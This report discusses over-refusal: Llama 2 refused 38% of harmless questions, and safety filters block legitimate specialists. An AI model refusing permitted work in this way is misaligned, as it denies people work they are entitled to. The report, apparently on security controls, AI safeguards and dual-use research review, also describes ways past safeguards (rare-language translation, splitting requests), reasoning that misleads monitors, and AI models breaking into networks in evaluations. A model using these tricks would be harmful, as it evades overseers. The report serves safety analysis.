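| Keeping a documented standard configuration | 97 |
| Enforcing access permissions | 91 |
| Switching off unneeded functions | 85 |

Rahman and Williams then used a statistical method to group controls with similar scores, which identified 20 "critical" controls. Together, these addressed 134 of the 135 techniques that had any control, and an average of 72% of the techniques each attacker used. The remaining 81 controls together addressed only 111 techniques. A small company with no security programme could therefore start with the 20 critical controls and cover most known techniques.

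This is useful for setting priorities, but it doesn't show that the 20 controls would stop 72% of attacks. The mapping records only that a control may help, not whether it is enough on its own. It lists 35 controls against attackers who look for carelessly stored passwords, which could mean that a company can choose any one of them or that it needs many at once.

Broad controls also score well partly because they are broad. "Monitor the system" can mean anything from a free program whose warnings nobody reads to a team that watches the network day and night. The seven measures are also not independent. Most of them depend on how many techniques a control addresses, so the same eight controls rank highest on nearly all of them. Rahman and Williams also left out cost, and they used version 10 of ATT&CK, which MITRE has since revised many times. They published their data and code so that others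 could repeat the analysis with newer versions.

### How accurate the links are

All these counts depend on analysts linking the right controls to the right techniques. Linking them by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Enhancing RMF and ATT&CK Mapping Accuracy through Sentence-BERT and Mitigation Parameters Integration* (2026) tested software for the South Korean military, which must apply security controls to its weapon systems.

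Matching controls directly to attacks is difficult because NIST's wording describes what an organisation should do, while MITRE's describes what an attacker does. The software therefore compares each NIST control with ATT&CK's list of mitigations, which are worded more like the controls, then follows MITRE's existing links from mitigations to techniques. The best version combined this method with a direct comparison of controls and techniques, and found 74% of the links in the Center's expert mapping.

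That figure is somewhat too favorable because it leaves out controls for which the software suggested no techniques. The software can also suggest too many links, because a general measure, such as dividing a network into separate zones, is connected to many techniques. The experts' mapping has gaps too, so a missing link could mean either that a control doesn't help or that nobody has recorded how it helps.

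Even software that matched the experts perfectly would only reproduce their opinions. To find out whether the opinions are right, someone has to install the controls and attack the system.

### 831 proposals for AI

Many catalogues of AI controls have a more basic problem, because they don't specify which threat each control is for. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. It recorded whether each document connected its mitigations to risks explicitly, only implied the connection (for example, by mentioning a danger in a mitigation's name) or made no connection.

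| Link to risks | Documents | Mitigations in those documents |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7 | 539 |
| Implicit | 2 | 221 |
| None | 4 | 71 |

Documents with explicit links supplied about two thirds of the mitigations, a larger share than the count of documents suggests. But an explicit link can still point to a control that doesn't exist yet. One framework pairs the risk of an AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" with the instruction to implement an "AI alignment validation system", though researchers don't yet have a reliable way to verify an advanced model's goals.

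Most of the 831 mitigations concern how organisations manage AI. Saeri and colleagues classified only 101 (12%) as technical and security measures. They counted 127 for testing and auditing and 125 for general risk management, but nine for training models to follow human values and intentions. A developer could adopt dozens of these measures, as with those in NIST's generative AI profile, without changing the model itself.

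Saeri and colleagues caution that the number of times a measure appears doesn't show how important or widely adopted it is. They also didn't assess how well the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. The same name can also cover different measures. "Red teaming", in which testers play the part of attackers, refers to different methods and different testers in different documents, so two companies could both report having done it after very different amounts of work.

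The team tried using language models to extract mitigations from the documents, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed them, so people did the final extraction. A company that uses a chatbot to fill in its own threat catalogue could end up with controls that appear in none of the sources.

### When basic controls would have worked

The best recent evidence for the listed controls comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, reports a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the NCSC's conclusion that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

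Many of the attackers used software designed for security testers, along with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The software searched for systems exposed to the internet, tried weak passwords and abused the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the NCSC noted that these attackers were exploiting simple problems that organisations had neglected for years, such as a forgotten access key, rather than known flaws that companies had failed to patch.

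AI developers had a similar experience over the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

This is good evidence that familiar controls work against common attacks, even when AI carries them out. It is also evidence that many organisations haven't installed those controls. The victims needed someone to find and cancel the forgotten key, not a longer catalogue of controls. AI has made delay more dangerous because an attacker's software can now find such a key in minutes.

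The NCSC's conclusion is an expert judgement, though. Nobody compared similar organisations with and without the controls. The agency also mainly sees attacks that somebody notices, and current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Its evidence might not include a quiet attacker who got past good defences. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

### A hardened network that fell anyway

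A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gave a more worrying assessment. Two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute hadn't planted a flaw for them to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* adds that one model broke into the network on every run.

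The simulated-network test is closer to a real test of controls than any mapping of threats to controls, because the defences were in place and the attacker could keep looking for a way round them. A simulated network isn't a real company, and one network can't show how often good controls fail elsewhere. But the test does show that an AI model can compromise a well-defended system even when nobody has deliberately planted a weakness.

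The two findings are compatible. The November finding was about tools that ordinary attackers already use, while the December finding was about much stronger models in a test. Good basic security can stop most current attacks and still fail against future ones. Since open models are only months behind the best closed ones, the November finding may not hold for long.

The NCSC now thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Its advice to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours is mostly familiar, but organisations have to apply these controls faster and more thoroughly than before.

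### Safeguards on AI models

Attackers can try thousands of variations on a request to get past the safeguards inside an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main safeguard techniques and found that all of them help but none is reliable in every situation.

| Safeguard | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model doesn't learn some dangerous material | Filters make mistakes, and work less well on narrow behaviours |
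| Training on known attacks | The model learns to refuse them | Attackers find new ones |
| Filtering requests and answers | Harmful text doesn't reach the user | Some attacks get past the filter |
| Monitoring the model's written reasoning | Developers can spot a harmful plan | A model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead |
| Human approval | A person can stop a bad decision | People trust the system too much or can't keep up |

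Some ways around these safeguards need little skill. A user can translate a forbidden request into a language that was rare in the training data, or split it into questions that look harmless on their own. For instance, someone who wants to steal a car might ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires start the engine. A filter that judges each conversation separately might pass both.

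In one exercise, volunteers produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers have since reported falling success rates for prompt injection in models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but Bengio and colleagues judged the rates still relatively high for an attacker allowed ten attempts. Newer models resist many of the published attacks, and people keep finding new ones.

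NIST reached a similar conclusion about both chatbots and older kinds of AI. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, lists mitigations beside the attacks and describes their serious limits. Researchers have proposed many defences against images or text designed to fool a model, but others have then broken them with stronger attacks. A defence that withstands known attacks may therefore fail against an attacker who has studied it.

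It is also hard to know which safeguards developers use. They train almost all leading models on known attacks, but differ widely in their other safeguards and in how much they disclose. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### How much a second layer adds

Because each safeguard is imperfect, Bengio and colleagues recommend "defence-in-depth", or using several independent safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. They compare it to preventing infection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing.

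The benefit depends heavily on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose an AI company has two filters, each of which stops 80% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the second stops 80% of whatever gets past the first:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If both filters miss exactly the same requests, 20% still get through and the second filter adds nothing. For 1,000 harmful requests, the possibilities look like this:

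| How the filters fail | Missed by the first | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same requests | 200 | 0 |
| Independently | 200 | 40 |
| The second catches half of what the first misses | 200 | 100 |
| Always on the same requests | 200 | 200 |

A catalogue would list two controls in every case, each with the same success rate. Finding out which row applies requires testing the filters together and counting the requests that get past both.

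Two filters trained on the same examples are likely to fail together. Both might recognise a request for bomb-making instructions in English, for example, but miss it in Morse code. A second layer is better if it works differently. If a chatbot gives someone the design of a dangerous virus, a DNA supplier that checks its orders can still refuse to make it, and the trick that fooled the chatbot won't work on the supplier. Bengio and colleagues also count controls on the materials for a biological attack as part of the defence against AI misuse.

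Even independent layers can protect less than expected when attackers learn from their mistakes. The 4% in the example is an average over many different requests. Someone who finds one of the 40 requests that work can send it again, or post it online for others to copy, until the company notices and blocks it. Monitoring for repeated misuse and fixing failures quickly may therefore be more useful than adding a third filter of the same kind.

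Bengio and colleagues think layering controls helps mainly with accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and less with broad social effects. For example, no combination of filters would prevent AI from disrupting the job market.

### What a useful entry should record

An entry in a catalogue would be much more informative if it recorded evidence for the control, its cost, the person responsible and the remaining risk. Risk registers already give each risk a priority and an owner. The company with the stolen-password problem could extend its entry like this, using invented figures:

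| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A thief signs in with a stolen staff password |
| Control | Two-step login |
| Installed | On 460 of 500 accounts, counted on 1 November |
| Evidence | Testers with valid passwords failed in 48 of 50 attempts |
| Known way round | A fake login page worked in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cost | $8,000 a year |
| Owner | Head of IT |
| Residual risk | 3% chance a year of a $500,000 loss, down from 10% |
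| Next review | 1 February, or sooner if attackers change their methods |

The table shows that 40 accounts have no protection and that fake login pages are the next problem to solve. It also lets the company judge whether the control is worth the money. By NIST's exposure formula, the control reduces the expected loss from $50,000 a year to $15,000, so the company spends $8,000 to save $35,000. The probabilities are rough estimates, and the entry should also give their sources so that someone can correct them.

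Evidence needs a date and a description of the test, because a result depends on who tried to break the control and how hard they tried. Bengio and colleagues warn that a test that finds no problem doesn't show that the risk is low, especially when the testers had little time or access. The control's owner should be a named person or post with the authority to fix it. If nobody owns it, the 40 accounts may still be unprotected at the next review.

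For many AI threats, nobody can yet credibly quantify the residual risk. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI developers generally don't set explicit numerical limits on risk in their safety frameworks. A developer can still record how many attacks its testers tried, how many succeeded and which kinds they left out, and enter the residual risk as "not measured" until it has a credible estimate.

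## Can reviewers recognise dangerous research in advance?

A reviewer can pass a dangerous project (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm). Prior review is worth having only if it catches most dangerous work without stopping too much harmless work. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* reports that some researchers think US policy overlooks research of concern, while others think it discourages valuable work. The official record contains little evidence, but it gives some support to each complaint.

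### Four projects in seven years

Under the 2017 policy, NIH and other agencies had to refer a project to a panel at HHS if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful. The *Research Reviews* page of ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the panel, lists all four projects the panel reviewed.

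| Referred | Subject | Panel's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu might come to spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded until August 2020 |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Only the rest funded |
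| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Nothing funded |

Even this short record is inconsistent. According to an earlier HHS page, the panel had found some of the 2019 work acceptable with extra safeguards, but the funding institute then chose other methods. Depending on which page is right, the panel turned down one project in four or two.

The 200 to 300 projects a year that NIH told GAO it supported on the agents covered by the dual-use rules are a poor comparison for the four referrals, because most research on a dangerous microbe doesn't try to make it more dangerous. The funding pause of 2014 is a closer comparison. It applied to 21 projects at once, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), although it used a different definition.

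The panel could judge only what the agencies sent. GAO found that HHS had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", so officials could interpret it differently and HHS couldn't be sure it was seeing every relevant proposal. HHS still hadn't fixed this by December 2025. Scientists may also have proposed little of this work, or avoided it because they expected trouble. The number of referrals alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

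### The EcoHealth grant

One grant shows how reviewers' forecasts can fail. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had NIH money to study bat coronaviruses, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of the work. In 2016, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded the grant, asked whether experiments combining parts of different coronaviruses fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the resulting viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease.

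NIAID accepted this, and in 2018 it decided that the experiments didn't need to go to the HHS panel either. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to report immediately if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the natural strain.

The progress report for the grant's fifth year was due in September 2019. EcoHealth submitted it in August 2021, after NIH finally asked for it. NIH concluded from the report that a virus had exceeded the limit. EcoHealth disagreed and said it had described the same experiment a year earlier. NIH doesn't believe the experiments were connected to the virus that causes Covid-19.

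The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) criticised both organisations' monitoring. NIAID's procedures told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a project for further review. But the auditors didn't judge the science, so they didn't say whether NIAID should have referred EcoHealth's project. A virus that grows faster in a laboratory won't necessarily spread faster among people.

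The growth limit was sensible because it allowed for the forecast being wrong. But it depended on somebody reading the results on time, and for almost two years nobody at NIH followed up on the missing report.

### The projects suspended in 2025

NIH made very different choices after President Trump's order in May 2025, suspending 40 projects as possible dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's translation of the report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics, so experts don't generally expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and didn't use the pathogen directly.

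Treatment Action Group (2025) counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. NIH had flagged twelve of them under the category for making a microbe resistant to treatment or harder to detect. The group says most used common techniques to find the genes behind existing resistance, and that others tried to weaken the bacterium. It campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, but its explanation is plausible. A search for resistance genes can easily match the rule's wording, because a standard way to test a gene is to change it and see whether the drug still works.

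The work carries some risk, since a laboratory worker could catch a resistant strain. That is a reason for good laboratory safety, but such an infection would be far less serious than a pandemic.

NIH's experts had tried to remove some of these projects. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that NIAID staff had listed the projects that might fit the definition, then "inappropriately" decided which ones did and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that his order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe. Memoli also flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension.

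More than a year later, the 40 projects were still on hold because the government had yet to set up the body that would review them. NIH can argue that the long list was only a first screen and that proper decisions would follow, but this would be a good defence only if those decisions had followed quickly.

Some critics thought the list also missed the most dangerous work. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime opponent of gain-of-function research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses fitted the new definition, and accused the officials in charge of failing to report them. No independent panel has checked this claim. If Ebright is right, NIH's list left out many projects that met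 the definition, in addition to including many that did not.

### Do reviewers agree with one another?

If two competent panels reach opposite decisions about the same proposal, at least one is wrong. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* calls data on reviewers' judgement critical to improving the review process, but officials have published very little of it. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern* describes how three large British research funders began in 2005 to check grant applications for possible misuse, and notes how little anyone said publicly about how such assessments worked in practice.

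The dispute inside NIH is an imperfect test of whether reviewers are consistent. The staff decided which projects met the definition, while Memoli wanted every project that might meet it, so their lists would differ even if they agreed about the risks. The US advisory board's change of mind about the two bird flu papers is also weak evidence of inconsistency, because the authors had revised both papers before the board reconsidered them.

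Ordinary grant review gives more reason for concern. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications for cancer research and found essentially no agreement between reviewers who scored the same application. These applications were unusually hard to rank because all 25 had eventually won funding, and the reviewers were judging quality rather than danger. Reviewers may find it easier to agree on danger in extreme cases, such as a proposal to make Ebola spread through the air.

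Reviewers must also weigh benefits, and experts disagree about those too. GAO asked eight specialists whether gain-of-function research of concern had helped produce vaccines and treatments; four said it had and four said it had not. Even if all eight agreed on the danger, a panel drawn from those who said yes would probably approve projects that those who said no would reject.

### Reviewing by agent and by outcome

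Some rules apply to a list of dangerous agents, while others apply to any experiment likely to have a dangerous outcome. The choice affects which mistakes reviewers make.

| | List of agents | Likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer does | Looks up the name | Predicts the result |
| What it tends to miss | New and unlisted agents | Results that nobody expected |
| What it tends to stop by mistake | Harmless work with a listed agent | Routine work that matches the wording |

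Lists are easy to apply consistently, but they can be wrong about which agents matter. When GAO examined the US list of restricted agents, the list included the Congo Basin strain of mpox, which kills about 10% of patients, but not the milder West African strain, which caused the international outbreak of 2022.

Officials sometimes leave an agent off the list on purpose. Any laboratory that handles a listed agent must register and accept inspections, so listing the Covid-19 virus would have burdened the hospitals and testing centres responding to the pandemic. The law lets HHS waive these duties in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. As a partial solution, in November 2021 HHS listed deliberate combinations of the Covid-19 virus with harmful genes from the original SARS virus, but not the Covid-19 virus itself.

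Reviewing research by outcome covers agents that nobody has listed, but small differences in wording matter a lot. The 2017 policy covered pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. The government's biosecurity advisers warned in a draft report that this wording could lead officials to overlook some risky research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. A virus that kills only a small share of patients can still kill millions if it infects enough people.

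Outcomes are also hard to predict. As Gigi Gronvall told *Science*, researchers do experiments because they don't know the results. In 2001, Australian scientists who wanted to control mice by making them infertile added a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. A reviewer using a list limited to human diseases would have missed this experiment, and so would one who considered only the scientists' aim.

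Reviewers can use the two methods together. They can treat a name on a list as a reason to look more closely, use a forecast to decide whether the work starts, and rely on a limit like the one in the EcoHealth grant to stop it if the forecast is wrong.

### When dangerous projects are rare

Even accurate reviewers will raise mostly false alarms if few projects are dangerous. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and that reviewers catch 90% of these but also wrongly flag 5% of the rest:

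dangerous proposals flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

harmless proposals flagged = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

share of flagged proposals that are dangerous = 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

A reviewer who approved everything would be right about 99.9% of the proposals, compared with 95% for this system, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here. It is more helpful to see what different improvements would achieve:

| Change | Flagged | Dangerous among them | Dangerous but missed |
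|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 9 (1.8%) | 1 |
| Catch every dangerous proposal | 510 | 10 (2.0%) | 0 |
| Wrongly flag 1% instead of 5% | 109 | 9 (8.3%) | 1 |
| Send flagged proposals to a second, independent panel that is equally accurate | 33 | 8 (24%) | 2 |

A second panel removes most of the false alarms but misses about one more dangerous project. It also has to be independent of the first in practice, because if both panels misread the same vague sentence in a policy, they will make the same mistakes.

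The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to flagged proposals. If a specialist spends a day reviewing each of 509 flagged proposals, finding nine dangerous ones is well worth the time. If each flag instead leads to a year's suspension, stopping the same nine means losing about 500 years of harmless research. That is the problem with stopping work because of a first screen, as NIH did in 2025.

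Misses are much harder to count. In the example, reviewers clear about 9,500 proposals, one of which is dangerous. A random audit of 1,000 of them would have about an 11% chance of including it. If the auditors found nothing, they still couldn't confidently rule out that reviewers had missed 25 dangerous proposals. The 2026 policy allows random audits of projects whose researchers reported no concern. These audits would help to show whether reviewers miss dangerous work often, but not whether they miss it occasionally.

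### Judging AI models before release

AI developers have an advantage over virologists because the model already exists and they can test it. In cybersecurity the test can be direct, since an attack that takes over a browser either works or doesn't. OpenAI could therefore point to working attacks when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

In biology, nobody can responsibly test a model by having someone build a weapon with it, so developers use substitutes such as examination questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory tasks. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the real danger from a good score.

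The most realistic published test is a trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic material.

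Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but chance could explain the difference. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a huge effect on these novices, but not a moderate benefit or a small disadvantage.

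The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026 because it took place in summer 2025, and several generations of stronger models have come out since. It also studied complete beginners, but Anthropic's lower biology threshold concerns people with basic technical training, who might fail at fewer of the practical steps and gain more from good advice.

Results from written and computer tasks are more alarming. Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But these tasks don't test practical skills such as keeping cells alive, so developers who rely on written tests alone will probably overestimate what a beginner can do in a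 laboratory.

Developers have often responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards early. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. By September 2026, it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached Anthropic's lower threshold, which covers known weapons.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt is reasonable, because a trial with novices provides almost no evidence about whether a model could replace a leading weapons specialist, and very few people are qualified to judge a design that nobody has seen before.

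### Refusing legitimate requests

An AI model's safeguards also screen work in advance, one request at a time. They produce a false alarm when they block a request from a biologist or security tester who has a good reason to ask.

Early chatbots often refused questions because of alarming words. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

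Filters have improved since then. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But malicious requests are rare, so here too most blocked requests could be false alarms. An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 extra refusals per million ordinary conversations. If 100 malicious requests arrived over the same period and the filter stopped 96, only about one blocked request in 40 would be malicious.

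An average across all users also does not show how heavily refusals affect specialists, since most people never ask about viruses or software attacks. The effect can be large in security, where OpenAI's general model completed almost none of the advanced requests that its specialised model handled for approved users. Many of those requests would be legitimate if they came from a professional tester, and access tiers exist partly to reduce such refusals.

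The same safeguards can fail to stop a determined user, who can rephrase a question many times, and still deter a busy scientist, who may give up after the first refusal. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the novices using AI reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse.

### Which mistakes are more common

In biology, the 2017 system was more likely to produce misses than false alarms. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to refer it to the panel, the key term had no agreed meaning, and the panel saw very few proposals. Nobody knows how many misses occurred. The publications GAO reviewed identified no accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this kind of research. One of its eight experts blamed such research for the Covid-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the other seven identified no definite case.

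The 2025 suspensions tended to cover too much, at least for tuberculosis and antibody research. The new policy's heavy penalties for failing to report could continue this pattern. Ebright's complaint about virology illustrates how a strict rule can still fail to cover the research it was meant to control.

Developers of AI security tools probably refuse far more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because most people who ask are not criminals. The filters may still be justified, since one successful attack may do more harm than many refusals. For AI and biology, nobody yet knows whether developers are more often too strict or too lenient. Refusals are easy to count, but the harm from a model that developers wrongly considered safe might not appear for years, if at all.

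Better data on reviewers would be cheap to collect. HHS could give several panels the same old proposals, hide the results, and publish how often the panels agreed and how often they foresaw what happened. GAO has made a more modest request, that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews and the number of projects involved. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open once a new policy was in place. That policy now exists, but the space ASPR has set aside on its website for the 2026 reviews is still empty.
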